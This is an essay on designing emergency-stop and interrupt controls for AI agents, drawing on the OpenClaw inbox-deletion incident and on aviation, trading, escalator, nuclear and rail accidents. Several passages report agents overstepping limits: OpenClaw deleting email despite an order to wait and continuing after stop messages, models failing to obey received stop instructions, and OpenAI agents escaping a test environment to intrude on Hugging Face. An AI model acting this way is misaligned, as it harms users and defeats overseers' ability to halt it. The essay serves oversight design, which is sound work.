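# Designing emergency stop and interrupt controls for AI agents that people will press in a hurry

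## What it means to stop an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model asks for actions, such as sending an email or changing a record, and the software carries them out, often with nobody watching each step. An interrupt control is anything a person uses to halt or redirect an agent, such as a button, a key or a typed word. An emergency stop is an interrupt control for danger. It should end or reduce a harm with one human action and take priority over everything else the system is doing. An international standard, ISO 13850, covers emergency stops on physical machinery. Agent designers have no guidance as settled as that, although Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) included interruptibility among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, which, unlike earlier generative models, act directly on the systems they connect to.

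### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of an agent that was deleting her email. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. According to Krebs on Security (2026), OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life. Yue's copy ran on a Mac mini, and she sent it instructions from her phone.

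For weeks Yue had tested OpenClaw on a small "toy" inbox, where it proposed changes and waited for her approval. According to her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), she then gave it her real inbox and told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". Her screenshots show the agent instead running a series of commands on the mailbox, one of them under a comment about trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what was going on and whether it could describe what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, and she ran to the Mac mini and "killed all the processes on the host", according to a later message to the agent quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a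 Bomb'* (2026).

Her post drew close to 10 million views, according to Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, and later accounts disagreed about how many emails were lost. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, put the loss at over 200. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds, IBTimes UK reports thousands, and Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports the entire inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) states only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. None of these accounts traces its figure to a log. The loss may also have been partly reversible, since the comment in the command mentioned trashing, and Gmail keeps trashed mail for 30 days. Çıtak also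 reported that the agent recognised its error and stopped by itself, but Yue's own message contradicts this.

Much of the coverage also treats why the agent started deleting and why it did not stop as the same question. Yue attributes the start to compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session nears that limit, the software replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. She wrote that her real inbox was big enough to trigger this, and that the summary dropped her instruction to wait. That is a plausible inference, but she did not present it as the complete explanation. Windows Central reported that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and had not worked out whether she had missed one. Compaction explains the loss of an old instruction, but it does very little to explain why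 three new orders to stop had no effect.

The product's own code offers a better explanation. OpenClaw had a stop command, but Yue did not send it. The documentation of the time told users to send "/stop" as a message by itself, which would abort the current run, clear the queued follow-ups and stop any sub-agents (further agents that the first one had started). Six bare words had the same function: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The software trimmed the spaces from each incoming message, converted it to lower case and compared the whole message with that list. "STOP" would have matched, but none of her four messages did, including "STOP OPENCLAW". PC Gamer (2026) quoted a reply to her post that made the same point, and found it so odd that she never tried the bare word that it wondered whether the episode was real. The record rests on her posts and screenshots, but the old word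 list supports her account because it explains why those messages would not have stopped the agent.

A setting determines what OpenClaw did with Yue's messages instead. In one mode, it holds ordinary messages until the run has ended. In another, which OpenClaw's documentation gave as the default by June 2026, it passes them to the model once the current tool calls have finished. If Yue's copy was in a holding mode, an earlier default, the model did not receive her orders while the deleting went on. If it was in the other mode, the model received them and kept deleting. That is also possible, because experiments have found that models do not always obey an instruction to stop that they have received. The screenshots fit either case, but headlines about an agent that "ignored" her are accurate only in the second.

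The developers responded with OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, which expanded the list from six entries to twenty and allowed trailing punctuation. Two of the new phrases are almost identical to Yue's messages. A test in the same change still treated "do not do that" as ordinary chat, but by release 2026.2.24 OpenClaw (2026) had accepted that phrase, along with stop words in several other languages. Matching stayed strict, so "stop deleting my email" still does not stop the agent. The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, adds "halt" and drops "wait".

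This repair would have helped Yue that evening, but the next person in a hurry would still have to guess which phrases the system accepts.

### The agent loop and where a stop can act

The harness, the software around the model, runs the loop, holds the passwords and keys, and executes what the model requests. One turn of the loop goes as follows, and a stop can act on something different at each step.

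1. The harness assembles the context: standing instructions, the conversation so far, the results of earlier actions. A stop that arrives here as text is one more passage for the model to weigh against the rest.
2. The harness sends the context to the model, which generates a reply. The harness can break off the generation, and nothing outside has changed yet.
3. The reply contains a tool call, a request for an action such as "move these messages to the trash". The harness can decline to execute it. This is the last point at which a stop can prevent the action completely.
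4. The harness executes the tool call, which is in flight until it finishes. The harness can kill a program on its own machine or close a connection, but a request that has already left for another company's server may succeed anyway. The developers of GoClaw, a separate agent project, list network calls in progress among the limitations in GoClaw's *Panic Stop*.
5. The outside system makes the change. Once the agent can no longer take that change back by itself, as with a delivered email or a captured payment, it is an effect. A stop has nothing left to act on here, and what remains is repair.
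6. The harness adds the result to the context and returns to the first step, until the model replies without asking for another action.

A stop that works only at the first step is in-band, meaning it is a message that the model has to read and follow. A stop at any of the next three steps is out-of-band, because it acts on the harness and does not depend on the model's response. A person can also go outside the loop and revoke the agent's credentials, cut its network connection or shut down the machine. Yue's messages were in-band at best. Running to the Mac mini worked, and it was the crudest out-of-band stop available to her. The "/stop" command was also out-of-band, and she could have sent it from her phone, but it went in the same text box as ordinary messages and looked no different from them.

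A tool call can start a sub-agent, a second loop with its own context and tool calls, which may keep running after the first loop halts unless the harness tracks both. The same is true of programs the agent has left running in the background. OpenClaw's stop covers sub-agents, but its documentation tells users to ask the agent to kill background processes, which makes that part of the stop in-band again.

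### Emergency stop, pause, cancel and redirection

People mean several different things by "stop." The controls that do these things differ in how they affect the agent's current action, the rest of its plan, and its saved state, which is the record it could continue from.

| Control | Current action | Remaining plan | Saved state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Ends it, or contains it where ending it halfway would do more harm | Blocks all of it, including queued tasks and sub-agents | Keeps it as evidence; nothing resumes until a person deliberately resets the agent |
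| Pause | Lets it reach a clean break | Holds it unchanged | Keeps everything the agent needs to carry on from the same point |
| Cancel | Ends it in the ordinary way, with the usual tidying up | Drops the rest of this task and leaves other tasks alone | Keeps the history but gives up the unfinished task |
| Redirection | Usually lets it finish | Replaces it with a new instruction | Keeps it and adds the instruction to it |

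Confusing pausing, redirecting, and stopping an agent can let harm continue or waste work. If someone pauses a harmful task, it can continue as soon as anyone presses resume. Redirecting the agent relies on the model to interpret the correction correctly, and the current action runs to its end in the meantime. According to OpenClaw's documentation, ordinary steering does not interrupt a tool call. Using an emergency stop for a change of mind halts work that was going well, and someone then has to inspect and restart it.

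Existing products divide these functions differently. OpenClaw's "steer" setting redirects the agent. Its "interrupt" setting aborts the run and starts fresh, which amounts to cancelling and assigning a new task. The "followup" and "collect" settings hold messages until the run ends, so they interrupt nothing. All four settings use the same chat box. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Ctrl+C cancels the current generation, but killing the background sub-agents requires a different key combination, pressed twice within three seconds. An operator who knows only Ctrl+C may believe that everything has halted while the sub-agents are still running.

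### Pressing first and looking afterwards

An emergency stop should be designed for an operator who presses it before investigating. They have seen something that looks wrong but don't know what the agent is doing at that moment. The model may be generating text, a tool call may be running, or the agent may have made the first of two changes that belong together. Sub-agents may be working on tasks the operator has forgotten about. The agent may have already finished, or nothing may be wrong at all. So the stop has to be safe to press in any of these states.

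With a slow agent, an operator who looks before acting will often choose a better remedy. But looking takes time while the harm continues, and it may reveal nothing if the operator can see only the agent's own replies. Yue's first message asked for an explanation, and a minute later she was giving orders without having received one.

A stop that must work from any state cannot require a task number, an exact phrase or a different number of presses depending on what is on the screen. In GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, the effect of pressing Esc does depend on what is on the screen. According to GitHub's documentation, if no prompts are queued, the first press shows a reminder, and a second press within half a second ends the running operation. If prompts are queued, the second press removes the most recent one and the work continues. If a permission dialog is open, a single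 press denies only that request. This is reasonable for a key that GitHub describes as a tool for gradual, targeted intervention, and Ctrl+C provides a hard stop. But a frightened user who presses Esc can't predict what it will do without knowing the program's state.

Stopping an agent must also leave its unfinished work in an acceptable state. Killing every process on the Mac mini worked well for Yue because each email goes to the trash separately, so stopping the purge halfway saved the remaining emails. But stopping a transfer between two accounts after the money has left one and before it reaches the other is worse than finishing the transfer or never starting it.

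To make the trade-offs easier to compute, suppose an online shop's customer-service agent issues 30 refunds a minute at $40 each, or $1,200 a minute and $20 a second. Four sub-agents share the work equally, so each issues one refund every eight seconds. An outside payment service moves the money. The shop can send requests to that service but cannot stop a refund once the service has begun processing it.

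Suppose a fault makes this agent refund customers who are owed nothing. If the operator typed messages for three minutes, the time between Yue's first and last, the agent would issue 90 refunds, worth 3,600 dollars. If a stop halted three of the sub-agents but missed the fourth, that one would still pay out 300 dollars a minute. When the operator presses stop, any of the four may also be waiting for the payment service to answer a request, so nobody at the shop can tell whether that money has moved. If each sub-agent handles one refund at a time, at most four refunds, or 160 dollars, are uncertain, and the shop would lose as much if the operator waited eight seconds for a better moment to press.

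## What people do when they reach for a stop in a hurry

Each second of hesitation in stopping the refund agent costs 20 dollars, but people who have to stop a machine quickly make other mistakes too. Some shut down the part that was working, or try a repair that spreads the fault. Others see the danger and press nothing, or carry on with something the rules required them to abandon. Investigators have reconstructed several such cases in detail, two of them second by second from flight recorders.

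### Shutting down the wrong engine

On 8 January 1989 a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was climbing away from London towards Belfast when part of a fan blade broke off in its left engine. The pilots felt heavy shuddering and smelled burning, but no warning light or alarm indicated where the trouble was. According to the official account, *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990), the captain switched off the autopilot after 8 seconds and asked the first officer which engine was causing the trouble. The first officer began to say "left" and changed it to "right". Nineteen seconds after the shuddering began, the captain told him to throttle back the right engine, which was running normally.

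The shuddering stopped within two seconds, but this was a coincidence. The crew had also disconnected the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power automatically, and that most probably allowed the damaged left engine to settle. At 43 seconds the captain ordered the right engine shut down, then held off to see what happened, and radio calls delayed the shutdown further. The crew cut the right engine's fuel at 2 minutes 7 seconds. The smoke and the smell then cleared, which finally convinced the captain that he had been right. The left engine ran at reduced power through the descent and produced more power when the captain needed it on the approach to East Midlands Airport. It failed about four minutes later, 2.4 nautical miles from the runway. The crew could not restart the right engine, and the aircraft struck the embankment of the M1 motorway near Kegworth. Of the 126 people on board, 47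 died.

The left engine's vibration gauge showed which engine was faulty. It stood at the top of its scale for about three minutes, but neither pilot noticed. Its pointer was small and close to a larger digital reading in the same colour. Many passengers and three cabin attendants saw fire or sparks coming from the left engine, but nobody corrected the captain when he announced that he had shut down the right one. Trimble suggests that passengers assumed the pilots knew more than they did, and the three attendants later said they had not heard him mention the right engine. About seven minutes after the shutdown, the captain began to review what had happened, but a message from air traffic control interrupted him and he did not resume.

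Trimble does not treat the first wrong move as the fatal one. Without a clear reading from the instruments, the crew could reasonably have reduced power on each engine in turn to find the bad one, because a pilot can open a throttle again. Restarting an engine is much harder. The crew had about 50 seconds to try, and the checklist for their situation covered only the left engine.

The second crew had a warning that identified the failed engine. On 4 February 2015, TransAsia flight 235, a twin-propeller ATR 72, had been in the air for 37 seconds when a faulty control unit apparently feathered the propeller of engine 2, turning its blades edge-on to the airflow so it gave no thrust. A master warning sounded, and the cockpit display showed the procedure for a flame-out of engine 2. *TransAsia Airways Flight GE235* (2016), the official Taiwanese report by the Aviation Safety Council, records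 that the captain disconnected the autopilot 3 seconds after the warning. At 5 seconds he announced that he would pull back engine 1, which was working. The other pilot said "wait a second cross check", but the captain had already moved the lever.

The other pilot then worked through the check aloud and confirmed that engine 2 had failed. The captain answered "okay" but left engine 1 at reduced power. As the aircraft slowed and the stall warnings began, he brought engine 1 back to idle and then shut off its fuel, 46 seconds after the first warning. Sixty-three seconds later, he said he had "pulled back the wrong side throttle". Moments after that, the aircraft hit an overpass and went into the Keelung River, killing 43 of the 58 people on board.

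Haste was only part of the reason for the captain's error. The Aviation Safety Council found that his training records showed continued difficulty with emergencies, including engine failure at take-off, and that the airline had not dealt with it. Even so, a display that named the fault and a colleague who objected at once were not enough to make him switch to the correct control. An emergency stop that asks the operator to choose a target risks the same kind of error. If one of the refund agent's four sub-agents is faulty and each has its own stop button, a hurried operator could press any of three wrong buttons. A single button for all four avoids that choice but interrupts some legitimate refunds, which the shop can issue later.

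### The quick fix at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because its order router kept buying and selling. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the failure to a routine software update. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

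The router ran on eight servers. In late July a technician copied new code to seven of them and missed the eighth, which still held a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out small orders to fill a customer's larger one, and used a running count to determine when to stop. Knight had moved the counting code elsewhere in 2005 and had not tested Power Peg again. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. So when a flagged order reached the eighth server, it sent small orders into the market without a working count to stop it when the larger order was filled.

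| Time on 1 August | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 8:01 a.m. | An internal system emails staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 such messages before the market opens. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens. Senior staff see a large position building up in an account that collects trades from several sources, and cannot quickly tell where it comes from. |
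| Over the next 45 minutes | The technology team looks for the cause while the router keeps trading. In one attempt at a repair, it removes the new code from the seven servers that were working. |
| About 10:15 a.m. | The router stops sending the orders. |

Removing the new code made things worse because only that code had kept Power Peg from running on those seven servers. Without it, they began doing what the eighth was doing. By the end, Knight had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading.

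The technicians' decision to go back to the old release was understandable, since that is a standard remedy, and often the right one, when a system misbehaves on the first day of a new release. But it would work only if their diagnosis was correct, and they had to make that diagnosis while Knight was losing money. Disconnecting the router from the market would have worked whatever the cause. It would also have left customers' orders unfilled and Knight holding billions of dollars in unwanted shares, so there were reasons to hope for a repair instead. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in such an incident, and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

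An operator who rewrites the refund agent's instructions while it is running, or restores last week's version, is also guessing at the cause before stopping the agent. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face, by contrast, detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

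### The escalator at Davis station

People don't need to know what is wrong before they press an escalator's stop button. The button is red and marked, anyone may press it, and it halts one machine. On 27 February 2026, shortly before five in the morning, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, on the Boston area's MBTA transit network. The steps caught his clothing, and his shirt tightened around his throat. According to Perez, surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

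The accounts disagree about when anyone called for help. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that a passer-by called 911 after about 18 minutes, which brought the staff. Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026) reports that nobody had contacted emergency services when the employee arrived. Infobae and Perez agree that none of the riders pressed the button.

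Five months later, on 31 July, it happened again at the same station. A woman fell when her clothing caught in the machinery, but this time a fellow rider hit the emergency stop, according to Elevator World's *Un incident sur les escaliers mécaniques du MBTA* (2026). She came away with a hand injury. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) describes a similar case from June, in which passers-by pressed the button and the trapped person was unhurt.

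Three incidents are too few to show why people pressed the button in two of them and not in the other, but the situations differed. The rider who pressed it in July was directly ahead of the woman on the escalator, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). In February, people were using the staircase alongside, and most of them would have come upon a man already down. They may have thought he was drunk or that the staff knew. News coverage of the February death had also been running since May, so riders in July had more reason to think of the button.

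Indifference seems too simple an explanation, at least for the two who stopped and tried to help. They pulled at the man while the machine choking him kept running. Summer Yue did something similar when she typed orders to OpenClaw and never sent its stop command. In both cases, people went for the familiar thing in front of them, a body to pull or a chat box to type in, and didn't use the control built for the emergency.

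### Carrying on when the rules say stop

If an aircraft is not at the right speed, rate of descent and configuration by a set height, its approach to landing counts as unstable, and the crew is required to go around, which means climbing away and trying again. The non-profit Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2017 that crews did so in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches.

Pilots who continue an unstable approach do so despite their training, a written rule requiring a go-around, and a colleague who can hear them break it. They continue partly because unstable approaches nearly always end in an ordinary landing, while a go-around uses fuel and time and has its own hazards. A crew that has landed safely from twenty unstable approaches has some reason to think the rule is too strict, and in places it may well be. But a crew about to have an accident could have the same record.

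People who supervise agents can pick up the habit in the same way. Agents often do things that look odd but turn out to be fine, such as opening an unexpected file or repeating a search, so operators learn to wait and see. Waiting is even more attractive if stopping also throws away an hour of good work. An operator who should press stop is then weighing a certain loss against a possible danger that has never been real before.

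### Slips, mistakes and narrowed attention

Psychologists separate slips from mistakes. In a slip, a person intends the right action but does another, such as reaching for one switch and hitting its neighbour. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the plan is wrong. A better layout can prevent many slips but does little about mistakes. Knight's technicians made a mistake, since they removed the code they meant to remove. So did the captain at Kegworth, who wrongly believed that the right-hand engine was failing. TransAsia 235 is harder to classify. The captain named engine 1 aloud before he shut it down, which suggests a wrong belief, yet he also agreed when his colleague confirmed that the failure was in engine 2.

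A mode error is an action that would be correct in one state of a system but is wrong in the current one. Copilot CLI's Esc key invites such errors because its effect depends on what is on the screen. Similar errors can occur when people move between machines. The Kegworth captain suspected the right engine partly because he thought the smoke was coming from the passenger cabin, which he believed got most of its air from that side. According to Trimble, this reasoning would have held fairly well on other aircraft the captain had flown. People who use several agents will likewise press one product's stop key in another out of habit.

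Frightened people also take in fewer signals and tend to fix on the most obvious ones, which helps explain how two pilots could miss a gauge at its maximum for three minutes. Both captains added to their workload by switching off the autopilot before they knew what was wrong, so they had to fly by hand while working out the problem. The Aviation Safety Council found that this reduced the TransAsia captain's capacity to assess the emergency.

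Startle and surprise often occur together, but they are different. Startle is a reflex to something sudden, such as a bang, and the reflex itself passes in a second or two. Surprise occurs when events don't match what a person expected, and it lasts until they have worked out a new explanation. Agents seldom startle people, because a program deleting files makes no noise, but they do surprise them. An operator can spend a long time trying to make sense of a log before deciding that it shows an emergency.

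Trimble describes two effects of stress on a crew. They hurry to decide what the problem is, because a known problem is more comfortable than an unknown one, and then they fail to question their decision. At Kegworth, the shuddering stopped as soon as the crew acted, which made the decision harder to question. Trimble judged that only an exceptional crew would have doubted that their action had stopped it. Virtually every engine problem the pilots had met in the simulator had also ended with shutting an engine down, so under pressure they did what they had practised. The investigation found no evidence that stress had affected them abnormally, so a designer should expect similar behaviour from competent people.

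### How long it takes to notice, decide and act

Experiments on drivers give a lower limit for how quickly people can reach a stop. Green's 2000 review of braking studies found that drivers take about 0.7 seconds to brake when they expect the signal, 1.25 seconds when the car ahead brakes unexpectedly, and 1.5 seconds when something suddenly enters the road. Drivers who have handed control to an automated car are slower. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of such drivers in 2019 and found that they took 2.7 seconds on average to take back control. These drivers were sitting at the controls, and most of the experiments gave them a signal to act.

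Outside the laboratory, the times vary widely. A station manager in Washington shut down the escalators about 57 seconds after a person with a pushcart fell on one, according to *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026), a report by WMSC, the body that oversees safety on the city's metro. The table compares this with the other cases and shows how much the faulty refund agent would pay out in the same time.

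| From the first sign of trouble until | Time | Refunds paid at $20 a second |
|---|---|---|
| A driver brakes for a sudden obstacle | 1.5 seconds | $30 |
| The TransAsia captain starts to pull back the wrong engine | 5 seconds | $100 |
| The Kegworth captain orders the wrong engine throttled back | 19 seconds | $380 |
| The station manager in Washington stops the escalators | 57 seconds | $1,140 |
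| The TransAsia captain realises his error | 109 seconds | $2,180 |
| An employee stops the Davis escalator | Over 20 minutes | Over $24,000 |
| Knight's router stops sending orders | 45 minutes | $54,000 |

The rows are not all comparable, because the 5 and 19 seconds are times to a wrong action, and better pilots would have taken longer. Still, pressing the control accounts for very little of the delay. Cutting one second from the operator's reach saves the shop 20 dollars, while noticing the fault after one minute instead of twenty saves it 22,800 dollars.

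Noticing a problem is probably harder with an agent than with an engine or an escalator. The aircraft shook, and the man at Davis station was lying in plain view, but an agent's wrong refund looks like a correct one unless somebody checks what the customer was owed.

To estimate roughly how often people stop harmful AI systems, Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently code some 1,400 reported incidents under a protocol fixed in advance. They found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he retained. In cases involving agentic systems where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, people mostly lacked the technical capacity to do it. In cases of informational, economic and societal harm, they mostly lacked legal authority or an institution to exercise it. The 80 percent figure probably overstates how rarely stops succeed, because a stop that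 works early enough leaves no harm to report. It also covers AI systems of every kind, many of which had nobody watching them in real time, so it does not show how often an attentive operator would miss something.

### What a designer can assume about the operator

These assumptions are pessimistic, but a stop designed around them still works for a calm, well-informed operator.

- The operator does not know which part has failed, and may be confidently wrong about it even when the screen names the part.
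- The operator's hand moves before a colleague, a confirmation message or a second thought can catch it.
- Under pressure the operator does whatever they have practised. Someone who has only ever typed to the agent will type.
- If the trouble seems to end after the press, the operator will conclude that the press worked and stop looking.
- Left to choose between stopping the system and repairing it while it runs, a skilled operator will often try the repair.
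- The first person to see the problem may be somebody who doubts that the button is theirs to press.
- The operator will notice late, and after a run of false alarms, later still.

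## Choosing the state in which the agent comes to rest

An operator who presses stop before looking cannot decide how the agent should come to rest, so the designer has to decide that in advance for every kind of work the agent does. The aim is a safe state, in which the halted system does no further harm and people can leave it alone. A circular saw is in a safe state when its blade is motionless. A safe state is harder to define for an agent, because the software does nothing once it stops running but may leave behind a half-changed database, an open port in a firewall, or a customer waiting for a refund that will not arrive.

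The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk AI system in a safe state, but Perez points out that it does not specify what counts as a safe state. Machine designers have worked on that question for much longer.

### Fail-safe design

A system is fail-safe if losing power, a signal or a part brings it to its safe state. The usual method is to make the machine depend on a continuous supply, so that removing the supply stops it. In a typical emergency stop circuit, current flows through the button whenever the machine is running, and pressing the button breaks the circuit. A cut wire or a loose terminal also breaks the circuit, so these faults stop the machine instead of leaving it running with a button that doesn't work.

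Software can do the same with a permit that expires. Suppose the refund agent's harness can execute tool calls only while it holds a five-second permit, which a separate program keeps renewing. The renewals end when someone presses stop, but also when that program crashes or the network connection breaks. The faulty agent pays out 20 dollars a second, so after losing contact it could pay out at most another 100 dollars or so. A stop sent as a message may not arrive, because it needs a working connection when something has already gone wrong.

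This design would cause needless stops, because every network failure longer than five seconds would halt the shop's refunds, including the legitimate ones. That is acceptable for the shop, since customers can wait a few minutes for their money. A designer whose agent does more urgent work might choose a longer permit and accept a larger loss.

Fail-safe design also assumes that the system is safe without power. An escalator without power stands still, but an aircraft that loses all its engines can't stay in the air. When a system isn't safe without power, engineers add backup parts to keep it working until it reaches a place where it can stop.

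### Stop categories for machines

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. They differ in when the machine's actuators, the motors and valves that move it, lose power.

- **Category 0:** the actuators lose power immediately. The machine coasts to a halt or relies on mechanical brakes.
- **Category 1:** the machine brakes under power, and the actuators lose power once it has stopped.
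- **Category 2:** the machine brakes under power, and the power stays on afterwards.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and the manufacturer chooses between them by assessing the machine's risks. Category 0 is simpler and has less that can fail. Category 1 suits something like a heavy grinding wheel, which might spin for a minute after a power cut but which its motor can brake in a few seconds. Category 2 is normally ruled out because a machine that still has power can move again on a stray command or a controller fault, perhaps while somebody is reaching into it. The 2016 edition of the standard makes a narrow exception for machines that would become more dangerous without power. They may stay powered after an emergency stop, provided they monitor their standstill and cut the power without creating a new hazard if the standstill fails.

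The standard does not cover software agents, but its categories carry over fairly well. Killing the harness and revoking its credentials at once is a category 0 stop. Giving the harness a few seconds to end the current tool call cleanly, and then revoking the credentials, is category 1. Leaving the agent idle with its loop running and its credentials still valid is category 2. This is a reasonable way to build a pause but a poor emergency stop, because a queued message or a scheduled task can set the agent going again.

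Category 0 is the cautious choice for many agents, but stopping can also do harm. Perez notes that abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Investigators have documented how a reactor, a train and a car each became more dangerous because of something a person or program did to make it safe.

### The shutdown button at Chernobyl

At 1:23:40 a.m. on 26 April 1986, an operator at Chernobyl's fourth reactor pressed AZ-5, the emergency shutdown button. It sent the control rods into the core to absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. According to the timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, alarms for a rapid rise in power came on three seconds later. The operating log for 1:24 records severe shocks and rods that had stopped before reaching the bottom.

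The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which the agency's safety advisers revised their 1986 report, gives the likely explanation. Most of the rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. In normal running, when operators raised a rod to increase power, the graphite kept water, which also absorbs neutrons, from filling the space the rod left. With a rod fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod began to descend, the graphite pushed out the water beneath it, so the shutdown began by removing an absorber and speeding up the reaction at the bottom of the core. Full insertion took 18 seconds.

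How much this mattered depended on the reactor's condition. Partly lowered rods already have their absorbing tips in the active part of the core, so they slow the reaction as soon as they move. But that night almost all the rods were at the top, because the operators had been withdrawing them to keep the reaction going as xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core. They were running a test at 200 megawatts of heat because they could not reach the planned 700. The upper and lower halves of the core were behaving almost like separate reactors, so a surge at the bottom could grow by itself. Extra boiling also increased the power, which caused more boiling.

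The operating reactivity margin would have shown the operators the danger. It expresses how much absorbing capacity remains in the core as a number of rods, and their rules required at least 15. The computer that calculated it stood about 50 metres from the control console, needed 10 to 15 minutes for each result, and became unreliable during the test. The IAEA advisers thought the operator probably did not know the margin's value. The staff also believed the limit existed to keep the power evenly spread, and did not realise that the shutdown itself depended on it.

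Engineers had discovered the rod defect three years earlier, at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer informed the other plants and announced he would change the design, but he never did. Apparently many people in the industry believed the conditions in which the defect mattered would never occur.

Analysts disagree about how much the rods contributed to the explosion. The IAEA advisers considered their insertion "probably a decisive contributory factor" but accepted that nobody may ever know for certain. *Time-independent neutronic analysis of the Chernobyl accident* calculates that the rods played only a minor role and that boiling cooling water caused most of the surge. The advisers argued that the answer does not really matter, since the defect existed and could have caused the accident. That seems right for anyone designing a stop, because the operators had no other button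 for stopping the reactor.

An earlier shutdown might not have saved the reactor either. In 1986 the advisers wrote that an automatic shutdown, which the staff had disabled for the test, would have prevented the accident, but they withdrew that claim in 1992. The automatic system would have inserted the same rods into much the same core, and might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner.

### The parked train at Lac-Mégantic

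On the evening of 5 July 2013, a locomotive engineer working alone parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles from the town of Lac-Mégantic. The train had two sets of air brakes. The automatic brakes, fitted to every car, were held released by air pressure in a pipe along the train and were fail-safe because a drop in pressure applied them. The independent brakes, fitted only to the locomotives, needed air pressure to grip the wheels, so a loss of air would release them.

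The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Runaway and main-track derailment* (2014) describes how the engineer secured the train. He set seven hand brakes, which work without air, and the independent brakes. The railway's table called for at least nine hand brakes on a train of that length. He shut down four of the five locomotives and left the lead one running. Then he tested the hand brakes by releasing the automatic brakes, but he left the independent brakes on. The train stayed still, but the test did not show whether the hand brakes could hold it alone.

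The lead locomotive had been smoking, and shortly before midnight it was on fire. Firefighters used its emergency fuel cut-off, which stopped the engine at 11:58 p.m. and put out the fire by removing its fuel. They also switched off the electrical breakers in the cab, as railway instructions required. The firefighters and a railway track foreman discussed the train's condition with the rail traffic controller and then left.

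That engine had been driving the last working air compressor. Air now leaked from the brake system, lowering the pressure by about one pound per square inch (psi) every minute. By 12:58 a.m., the pressure in the locomotives' brake cylinders had fallen from about 70 psi to 27, and the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles per hour and derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic, where the fires and explosions killed 47 people.

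The automatic brakes were the last defence, but they apply only when pressure drops sharply enough, and this leak was too slow. When investigators repeated the sequence with a similar train, the automatic brakes never came on. A fail-safe device can miss a gradual failure, and the refund agent's permit could do so too if a failing control program kept renewing it after losing the ability to relay the operator's stop.

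Cutting the fuel was the right response to an engine fire. On level track, or with enough hand brakes set, the firefighters could have left the train safely afterwards. The danger appeared an hour later, when nobody was there.

### The robotaxi that moved again

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash using two reports that Cruise commissioned. The taxi braked late, struck the woman at 18.6 miles per hour and ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with her underneath, and started moving again about a twentieth of a second later.

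After hitting a woman, a Cruise car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. The car never detected that a person was underneath it. It could have continued for up to 100 feet, but it detected a slipping wheel, slowed down, and stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact.

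Cruise had designed the second movement as a safety measure, to bring the car to what the industry calls a minimal risk condition after a collision. Koopman notes that the name is too strong, since the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The software had classified the collision as a side impact, after which it makes sense to move out of traffic. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the engineering consultancy Exponent also found that the car had failed to detect where the woman was and was wrong about its own location.

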